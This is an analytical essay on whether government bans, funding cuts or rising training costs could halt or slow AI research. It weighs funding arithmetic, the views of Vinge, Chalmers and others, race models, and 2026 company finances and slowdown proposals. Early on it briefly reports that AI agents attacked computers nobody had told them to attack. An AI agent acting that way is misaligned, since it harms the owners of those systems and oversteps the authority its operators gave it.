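# Could government restriction or rising cost stop AI research, or are the rewards too large?

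## What it would mean for AI research to stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build computer systems that can do work that has so far required human thought. Writers have argued since at least the early 1990s over whether anything could stop it. Governments might stop it by withdrawing funding, banning the work, or controlling the chips and electricity it depends on. It might also stop if the next advance costs more than anyone will pay. The usual reply to both suggestions is that the possible returns are so large that someone will always find the money and people to continue.

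Stopping AI research was long a subject mostly for philosophers and novelists, but in the autumn of 2026 it became an ordinary political question. The heads of two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for slower development after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. When the Democrats then won the American midterm elections, investors feared stricter rules and sold AI shares. NDTV reported in *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9.3% in one day.

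Much of the argument runs at cross purposes, because people use "stop" for outcomes that have little in common.

### Halt, slowdown, delay, displacement

A *halt* is a lasting stop to a line of research everywhere it could be done. There is no real example in AI. The clearest fictional one is in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where a law against machines that imitate the human mind has held for thousands of years.

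In a *slowdown*, research continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

A *delay* moves one piece of work to a later date, when it goes ahead as before. For example, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January, as Lotz (2026) reported on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

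*Displacement* means that research stops in one place or under one funder and continues in another. In June 2026 Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of new data centres, the warehouses of chips that AI runs on. The bill has not become law. If Congress passed it and companies built the same data centres in Canada or the Gulf instead, that would be displacement.

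After a six-week delay, a developer reaches every later milestone six weeks late. A slowdown puts it further behind over time. At half speed, it reaches a milestone planned for one year from now a year late, and one planned for ten years from now ten years late.

A *moratorium* is an agreed or imposed suspension with an end date or a condition for ending, and it can lead to any of these outcomes. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for a suspension of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics proposed one lasting about ten years. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A six-month suspension is a delay if everybody ends it on time. A ten-year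 suspension might become something closer to a halt, because companies could fail and researchers could take up other work in that time.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, supports slowing AI development but opposes stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down and hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but denied that he wanted to halt training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced a delay at his own company. He argues against stopping on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. These are mostly reasons for not wanting a halt. Only the point about authoritarian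 states bears on feasibility, and it implies that research would be displaced rather than stopped.

Readers have not always distinguished between these terms. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word "paused", which Amodei had rejected for the industry as a whole. Forecasts that seem to conflict can also cover different periods. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian arm of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that limits on data centres were unlikely to slow the most advanced AI in the near term, because capacity already under construction should be enough through 2028. A supporter of such limits could agree, since Agrawal sees a bigger risk to projects planned for later years.

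### What would have to stop

Current AI systems are *models*, which are very large collections of numbers, called weights, that computers adjust until the model's output fits a body of data. To train a language model, the computer has it predict the next word or part of a word in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The whole process, called a *training run*, occupies many chips at once for weeks or months.

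*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from broad data. In later stages, developers use smaller and more selective material, or reward the model for completing tasks. Anthropic postponed pretraining, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a language model.

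*Compute* is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each piece of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of pieces of data)

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word-pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 475 years, and ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days. Nobody can do this on a few machines, which is why chips and data centres are so often discussed as a possible point of control. It is also why there are so few *frontier developers*, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

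Running a finished model is called inference, and a halt in research need not touch it. Fithian and Holliday's proposal depends on exactly this: manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train new models and produce inference-only chips instead, so that people could go on using the models that exist. Nor would the effects of AI stop spreading. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode about the slowdown plan, relay the view that even a freeze at today's capabilities would bring a change on the scale of the internet over twenty years. (The plan's own authors put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%.)

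AI research also includes experiments smaller than the largest training runs. According to UA.News, Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during its delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. A ban on only the largest runs would still allow such experiments.

### Who pays

Governments funded most AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for large laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and in Britain public research funds supported the university groups. A government that lost interest could do great damage to the field just by spending less on it, as the cuts of the 1970s and 1980s showed.

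Companies did AI research in those decades too, some of it very good, but they clearly overtook universities only in the 2010s. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that did much to start the present boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. Within a few years technology companies had hired many of the leading academics, and the largest training runs cost more than a university could afford. The sums are now far larger. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the stock market in November 2026, which UA.News calls the largest such offering in history.

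A government that does not fund AI research would have to ban it, make it more expensive or cut off its supplies to stop it, all of which take more political effort than trimming a budget. Shareholders, lenders and customers now hold most of the power to withdraw money, and they care about expected profit.

### The question in its early texts

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known early argument that the rewards of AI research are too large for it to stop. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected machines of greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called their arrival the singularity, a point past which existing ways of thinking about the future would fail. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, and that progress would continue even if all the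 governments of the world understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it. Every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so he thought a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge's argument shifts from displacement to impossibility. "Someone else" describes displacement, in which one country abstains and a rival goes ahead. His remark about all the governments of the world is a claim that a halt is impossible, which displacement does not establish. If every government forbade the work and meant it, the someone else would have to be a company or group beyond the reach of all of them, and Vinge does not explain who that would be or how they would pay for the machines. Rodriguez and Cox report that the 2026 slowdown plan predicts that, under its scheme, a covert project using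 smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is also a forecast, and an untested one, but it addresses Vinge's unexplained assumption that someone could carry on despite a worldwide ban.

His use of the word "every" is easier to defend. Because each small advance is useful in itself, a government faces hundreds of decisions to give up something that its companies, army and hospitals want, rather than one decision to refuse a dangerous machine.

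Vinge did allow that the singularity might never come, for technical rather than legal or economic reasons. Some participants at a 1992 workshop had guessed that the computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work. The speed of single processors did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers carried on by running many processors in parallel, and today's models train on chips of that kind.

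In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the forecast out much more carefully, in three steps: there will be AI of human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each step. He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. He did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the forecast would then amount to little more than "it will happen unless it doesn't".

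Chalmers divided defeaters into motivational ones, where the will is lacking, and situational ones, where the circumstances are. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where people decide they don't want such machines, and active prevention, "perhaps by legal, financial, and military means". Situational defeaters include disasters, such as a global war, and shortages of resources. A government ban is therefore motivational, and unaffordable expense is situational. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters at all, or that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

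He discusses expense only very briefly and gives no figures. He observes that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of resources such as energy, but that foreseeable energy supplies will probably suffice for many generations of improved machines, and he says something similar about money. This is thin support for a point on which half of the present dispute depends. He also expects the first step within centuries and each later one within decades, so a moratorium of ten or even fifty years would not contradict his forecast, though a government that wanted to stop AI research in 2026 would consider fifty years an enormous success.

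In a footnote, Chalmers recalls asking cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the American government would try to prevent such machines. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built them first. This resembles Vinge's view, but it is a prediction about what officials would choose to do. It is not evidence about what would happen if they and their counterparts abroad did try to prevent the machines.

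In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a Californian group that studied the risks of advanced AI, listed "speed bumps" that could slow progress. These were an end to Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the depletion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination, which included active prevention. They also listed accelerators, including better algorithms, demand for machines that can replace paid workers, and the advantage of getting there first. Most of the speed bumps would delay human-level AI rather than prevent it for good. Of the three texts, this one comes closest to addressing rising cost, because research becomes more expensive if each discovery takes more effort than the last.

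Vinge argued that frightened governments could not halt AI research. Later versions of the argument from rewards apply even to a slowdown. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing, in Quartz's paraphrase, that the prize is so glittering that nobody inside the race can be trusted even to slow it down. In September *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP report, named competition, the reluctance of the US government and geopolitics as the obstacles to a slowdown. The claim that research cannot even be slowed is stronger than Vinge's and easier to refute. Anthropic's delay does not refute it, since six weeks at one company is hardly a slowdown of the field. The delay is still a real sacrifice if, as Amodei writes, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

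Three claims are in dispute, and any of them could be true of a slowdown and false of a halt:

1. States can stop AI research, by withdrawing money, forbidding the work or controlling what it needs.
2. Expense can stop it, once the next advance costs more than anyone is willing to pay.
3. The rewards are so large that neither of these is likely to happen.

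## Why large rewards attract resources, and when they fail to

People who think the rewards of AI are too large for research to stop rely on four premises, though they rarely state them separately:

1. Advanced AI would be worth an enormous amount.
2. Whoever pays for the research can keep enough of that value to cover the cost and the chance of failure.
3. Governments will let the work continue, because they want the benefits or because they cannot enforce a ban.
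4. If one company or country gives up, a rival will carry on.

The first premise gets most of the attention, but it is not enough without the others. A technology could be worth trillions to the world and still attract no investors if the law forbade its sale or competitors could copy it at once.

### A funding rule

A funder who cares only about expected profit pays for a piece of research if

q × p × s × V > C

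Here V is the total value the technology would create, s is the *captured share* (the part of V that whoever pays for the research keeps), p is the chance that the research succeeds, q is the chance that the work and its use stay permitted, and C is the cost.

Suppose a new AI system would be worth $10 trillion, its developer could keep 5% of that, and the research has a 20% chance of success. Success would bring the developer $500 billion, so the expected return is $100 billion if the work is certain to stay legal. If there is a 50% chance of a ban, the expected return falls to $50 billion.

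| Case | V | s | p | q | Most the funder will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a ban | $10 trillion | 5% | 20% | 1 | $100 billion |
| Even chance of a ban | $10 trillion | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | $50 billion |
| Twice the reward | $20 trillion | 5% | 20% | 1 | $200 billion |
| Competitors cut the share | $10 trillion | 1% | 20% | 1 | $20 billion |
| Ban almost certain | $10 trillion | 5% | 20% | 0.01 | $1 billion |

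A larger reward can make up for a higher cost. If the research costs twice as much, doubling V is enough to keep the funder interested. An enforced ban is much harder to offset. If q is zero, no reward is large enough, and even with q at 0.01, V would have to reach $1,000 trillion, roughly ten times the world's annual output, before the funder would again pay $100 billion.

But q can differ from place to place, and a halt requires it to be close to zero everywhere that somebody could afford C.

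The rule also leaves out time. A moratorium postpones the reward, but a company that has borrowed money to buy chips cannot postpone its costs in the same way. To an investor who wants 15% a year, a payment ten years from now is worth about a quarter of the same payment today. A long moratorium could therefore ruin the companies it applies to, even if everyone expected it to end on time.

### How large the reward could be

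The most careful case for a huge V comes from growth economics. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could produce "explosive growth", meaning a year when world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak. World output usually grows about 3% a year. They take the idea seriously mainly because an economy can manufacture AI workers but not human ones.

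In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, whether AI leads to explosive growth depends on what an AI worker costs and how much of its output the economy saves and invests. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and calculate from chip prices that an equivalent machine would cost about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of about 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough for explosive growth. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is 10¹⁶, the machine would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling chip prices to close such a gap over time. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

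Epoch AI, where both men then worked, later built *GATE* (2025), a simulation that estimates how much the world should spend on AI. In it, investment buys chips and research, the resulting compute automates more and more tasks, and the automated economy produces more output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that gives people the most consumption over time.

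In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for Stargate, a data-centre project. The result follows largely from the size of the world's wage bill, about $50 trillion a year. If machines could eventually do all of that work, reaching that point a few years sooner would justify a very large investment now.

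Several assumptions push the figure up. In GATE, any task can be automated with enough compute, and software can replace human workers perfectly, even in jobs that would need robots. By default, the planner also knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring. Potlogea and Ho tested two of the more obvious objections. When they assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, the initial investment barely changed. When they also gave the planner an even chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above any level seen so far.

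Nobody invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho are not sure why. They suggest fear of regulation, punitive taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and ordinary caution, but say investors may also see something that the GATE model leaves out. They consider one of GATE's default forecasts, 23% growth in 2027, extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as qualitative.

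Arithmetic of this kind supports the first premise if full automation is possible, but it offers little support for the second or third. The planner in the default version has no competitors or shareholders and faces no risk of a ban, so s and q are both effectively 1. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), lists the absence of market structure and strategic behaviour among its main limitations.

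### Who keeps the reward

Competition is the most obvious threat to the second premise. If several developers sell models that customers find nearly interchangeable, prices fall towards the cost of running them. The world still gets V, but customers get most of it, and the expected return on the next round of research shrinks. Competition can still raise spending for a while, because each company fears being left behind.

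Private reward can also exceed social value. A developer does not pay for most of the damage its systems do to strangers, and it may profit from automation that mainly moves income from workers to shareholders. Investors may then be eager to fund research that a country would be better off without, which gives the government a reason to intervene.

Investors in November 2026 evidently expected to keep plenty of the rewards. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed its record share sale in a statement. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million at $83. Investors had asked for more shares than were available.

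Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) adds that seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, generally without voting rights. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each. Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two deals after fees.

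The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day's trading, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. Investors had valued it at $183 billion fourteen months earlier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic valued at $183 billion after $13 billion fundraise led by ICONIQ* (2025).

This is strong evidence that money is available for frontier AI research at a scale few people would have believed a few years ago. It is weaker evidence about what investors think AI will eventually be worth, because they can buy shares just to resell them at a higher price. Not all the money will go into research, since Anthropic's stated uses include operating expenses and taxes on its employees' shares. Several of the seven technology companies also have a motive that ordinary shareholders lack, because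 they sell chips or cloud computing and some of what they invest may come back to them as orders. Google's and AMD's purchases also counted towards commitments they had already made.

### Whether governments would forgo it

The fullest defence of the third premise is in section 3.1 of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, where they consider whether regulation could prevent explosive growth. They think regulation looks more feasible than it would have a decade earlier, because modern AI depends on large amounts of data and computing, and the necessary data centres are hard to hide. They add that large and visible failures of AI systems might frighten people into action.

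Erdil and Besiroglu discuss three kinds of restriction. Governments could limit very large training runs or make them more expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would be enforceable "for some time" for runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments could also forbid the use of AI in certain work, for example in courtrooms or in hospitals without proper human supervision. Or they could interpret intellectual property law so broadly that developers could not train on much of the available data or make money from the results. In the funding rule, limits on training lower q or raise C, limits on use reduce V, and broad intellectual property law can reduce s.

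Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such measures would last. They argue that AI might raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would create "formidable disincentives for imposing restrictions" and strong incentives to remove or evade them. Military advantage would also make governments reluctant to trust one another. They therefore expect restrictions to resemble the imperfect control of nuclear weapons more than the regulation of nuclear power, and cite Britain's failed attempt to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners.

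Their other argument concerns enforcement. Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given capability, so a limit that covers a few giant data centres today might have to cover many small ones later. They cite two estimates for computer vision, in which the compute needed for the same performance halved every 16 months and every 9 months respectively. At the faster rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take about 10²⁴ after seven and a half years. The human brain shows that the eventual requirement could be very small, and enforcing a limit that low might take surveillance that no state has attempted. But these estimates come from a period in which researchers were free to look for better methods. A ban that also stopped their experiments would slow the progress that is supposed to make it unenforceable.

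Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay the economic effects of AI but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They doubt that governments could keep growth at historical rates for several decades, though people sometimes cite them as saying that governments could not stop AI research. A ten-year worldwide halt to research, followed by a boom, would be consistent with their conclusion. It would also be consistent with their conclusion if research continued but laws against using AI in most jobs kept growth low.

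I also find their account of the incentives one-sided. The value of AI gives governments a reason to permit it, but most ways of collecting that value depend on the law. A developer needs permits for its data centres, courts that enforce its contracts, and customers who may legally use its product. A smuggler can sell a machine design once and disappear, but selling an AI service to hospitals and banks is much harder in a country that forbids it.

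The power that attracts investors can also alarm governments, so q may fall as V rises. Suppose a more capable system is worth $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, but frightens governments enough to cut its chance of staying legal from 1 to 0.05. The most a funder will pay then falls from $100 billion to $50 billion. A government might also take over the work itself. Private investors would lose their share, but the research would move to the government rather than stop.

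Investors can spend money to keep q high. In a 2025 interview, Dario Amodei said that pausing the technology was "just not possible", and that even his slight proposals for restraint had put "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". He was well placed to know what investors wanted, though he also had an interest in continuing. Yet investors oversubscribed Anthropic's share sale two months after he publicly asked the industry to slow down. According to UA.News, he called for binding federal law and postponed the company's next large training run less than two weeks after trading began. Investors who oppose a pause may tolerate a modest slowdown, especially one that also applies to competitors.

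A government that could stop AI would still have to decide whether to do so. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones worked out when a society should refuse a large gain because of its risk. In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk each year that everyone dies. Society chooses how long to use AI before giving it up for good.

Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI brings a gain of 10% of annual consumption against an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should go ahead. As people become richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

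How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, which economists often measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use AI for 40 years. People would end up about 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be roughly a one in three chance that they would not. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption would be up by 57% and the cumulative risk would be about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never begin.

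With γ at 2, there is also a limit to how much consumption can improve life. On the same figures, and ignoring ordinary growth, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now. A society with those preferences should refuse any single gamble with more than a one in seven chance of extinction, however much wealth it would gain if it survived.

Gains in life expectancy greatly change how much extinction risk is worth accepting. Society is then risking years of life to gain years of life, so the diminishing value of extra income no longer reduces the benefit. Suppose that people have a 1% chance of dying each year, that they discount the future by another 1% a year, and that AI would halve the death rate. The value of their future rises by a third even if they never become richer, and they should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%. A government's view of AI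 might therefore depend more on whether it expects cures for cancer and ageing than on how much growth it forecasts.

We still don't know from this how large the risk is. Jones also assumes that one society decides for the whole world, with no foreign power to consider.

### Whether rivals would carry on

The fourth premise often appears in a very general form, such as the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). *Technological completion conjecture* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum entry, summarises it as the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". Using the conjecture to show that AI research cannot stop is circular, because the conjecture applies only if these efforts continue.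 It also sets no date, so even a halt of several centuries would not refute it if research later resumed.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

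Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level x, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below x − d. It gains from doing so if x − d is greater than x(1 − e), the score it expects from losing, where e is the hostility between the teams. This condition simplifies to x > d/e, so the leader stays ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest possible hostility (e = 1), the leader chooses 0.3 and there is a 70% chance of disaster. If hostility is half as strong, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the teams are level, both choose zero safety and disaster is certain.

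The model explains very well why competitors might rush into something they all fear. But it cannot show that they would refuse to stop, because it assumes that every team takes part and includes no government to enforce an agreement. Two evenly matched teams would both expect a score of zero from the race, so they would prefer almost any enforceable halt. The difficulty is making the agreement and checking that the other side keeps it.

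Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make the boldest recent version of the premise. Their *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that people discover technologies in a largely fixed order, and that each one tends to appear soon after its prerequisites. For example, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and rival claims to the telephone reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876. *The future of AI is already written* also estimates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

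Two of the three founders, Besiroglu and Erdil, gave only about even odds in their 2023 paper but now call full automation inevitable. The claims are compatible because the essay gives no date, though the later one is much harder to test.

Simultaneous invention shows that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult invented the same process independently. But this doesn't show what would have happened if every government had forbidden both men to work on it. GPT-4 doesn't show what would happen under a ban either, because hardly anyone was trying to prevent it when OpenAI built it.

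Barnett and colleagues argue that government restriction works when a technology has good substitutes and fails when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. They also concede that barriers can cause delay. Since they rule out only a permanent halt, a supporter of a ten-year moratorium could agree with them.

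Luke Drago, co-founder of another AI company, objects in his reply, *Technocalvinism*, that Mechanize's theory is unfalsifiable. If people leave a technology undeveloped, Mechanize can always say that the technology's advantage was not decisive or that not enough time has passed. Drago also challenges the evidence, pointing out that the Aztecs had wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although handcarts would have been useful even without draught animals. I think the falsifiability objection is good, though Mechanize could answer it by saying in advance how large a technology's advantage must be, and how long a ban on it must last, before the ban counts as a failure of the theory.

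In another reply to the determinism argument, *Water Above the Ocean* agrees that economic forces largely shape societies, but argues that the speed and route of a change still matter. Britain was always going to lose its empire, in this view, but Canada left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people. During a delay, people will die whom a better technology could have saved. But the delay may still be worthwhile if it gives a society time to prepare, even when a halt can't be achieved.

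Drago's most useful point is about AI's shortage of talent, which he describes as extreme. He notes that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and had to add another half a billion. He is less persuasive when he argues that a company which thinks automation is inevitable should not need to recruit staff to bring it about, because a company can be certain that somebody will build a technology and still want to hire the builders. The shortage matters more. If only a few people can push the frontier forward, their refusal to take part would slow the work, and money could not quickly fix that. Even if they are willing, a larger prize may mostly raise their pay. C then rises along with V, and the extra money buys much less research than it seems to.

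## How rising expense could stall AI research

AI research could run short of money even without government restriction. Each generation of frontier models costs more than the last. A developer pays first out of revenue and savings, then by borrowing or selling new shares. If profits are slow to appear, lenders and shareholders ask for better terms and eventually stop providing money. Spending then stops growing and may fall. In the funding rule, C now exceeds the expected reward even though q has not changed.

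Rising costs could slow the growth of compute or even bankrupt a leading developer, but neither would end AI research. Research would end only if nobody were willing to pay even for experiments far smaller than today's largest training runs.

### What the frontier costs

The best-known forecast of training costs comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which studied 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each final training run, it counted the cost of electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. It left out the chips' full price because a developer still has them afterwards. On this measure, the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive model anyone had announced, at $40 million. If the trend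 continued, a frontier run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

The billion-dollar training run now looks slightly behind schedule. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, while the 2024 trend implied about eighteen times by then. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2024 trend. It is hard to tell which is right, because developers often don't publish how many chips they used or for how long, and the chart may miss the most expensive runs.

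Costs rise this quickly because compute has diminishing returns. If a tenfold increase in compute brings one step of improvement, the next step of the same size takes another tenfold increase. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the chip performance a dollar buys has grown only about 49% a year since 2023, so developers have to spend more to make up the difference.

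Developers have also lengthened training runs, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027. After that, developers will have to use more chips at once or accept slower growth in compute.

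The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that experiments and failed attempts bring the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. In the four projects they examined most closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year earlier.

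### From cash to debt to new shares

Much of the money comes from a few very large technology companies, which build data centres, use some of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest. Until recently, their other businesses produced enough cash to pay for this. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which draws on company filings, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. This was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated. Only Microsoft generated enough cash from its operations to cover its spending.

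Alphabet has already raised money from both lenders and shareholders. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips), leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. It also borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion from new shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that the previous quarter was the first with negative free cash flow in Alphabet's 22 years on the stock market.

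Alphabet held $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a deficit of that size for more than seven years, and a single European fine accounted for over half of the deficit. But it plans to spend significantly more in 2027. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet intends to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and that Meta is considering $95 billion. Oracle borrowed $43 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to an analysis by the research firm GlobalData, reported by IT-Online.

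The quarterly totals show how quickly such a gap could grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the five companies' capital spending doubles every year and their operating cash grows by 25% a year.

| | Capital spending per quarter | Operating cash per quarter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | $230.4 billion | $198.6 billion | $31.8 billion |
| One year later | $460.8 billion | $248.3 billion | about $213 billion |
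| Two years later | $921.6 billion | $310.3 billion | about $611 billion |

By the end of the second year, the companies would need more than $2.4 trillion a year in outside money. They would probably slow down long before that.

Analysts already expect slower growth in spending. NDTV Profit's report on a note by the investment bank Jefferies gives a projection of $1.04 trillion in capital spending for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2027. Business Standard puts their 2026 spending at close to $750 billion, so the projected increase is about 39%. If the five companies' spending grew at that rate instead of doubling, the quarterly gap would be about $72 billion after one year and $135 billion after two.

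If instead nobody would lend to these companies or buy their new shares, and they did not want to use their savings, they could still spend nearly $199 billion a quarter between them, or somewhat less if Microsoft kept its surplus. That would be a cut of at least 14%, which would be painful for anyone who had planned on another doubling, but spending would still be far higher than a year earlier.

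OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed, since they have no search engine or online shop to support them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts obtained by the writer Ed Zitron, verified by the Financial Times and summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

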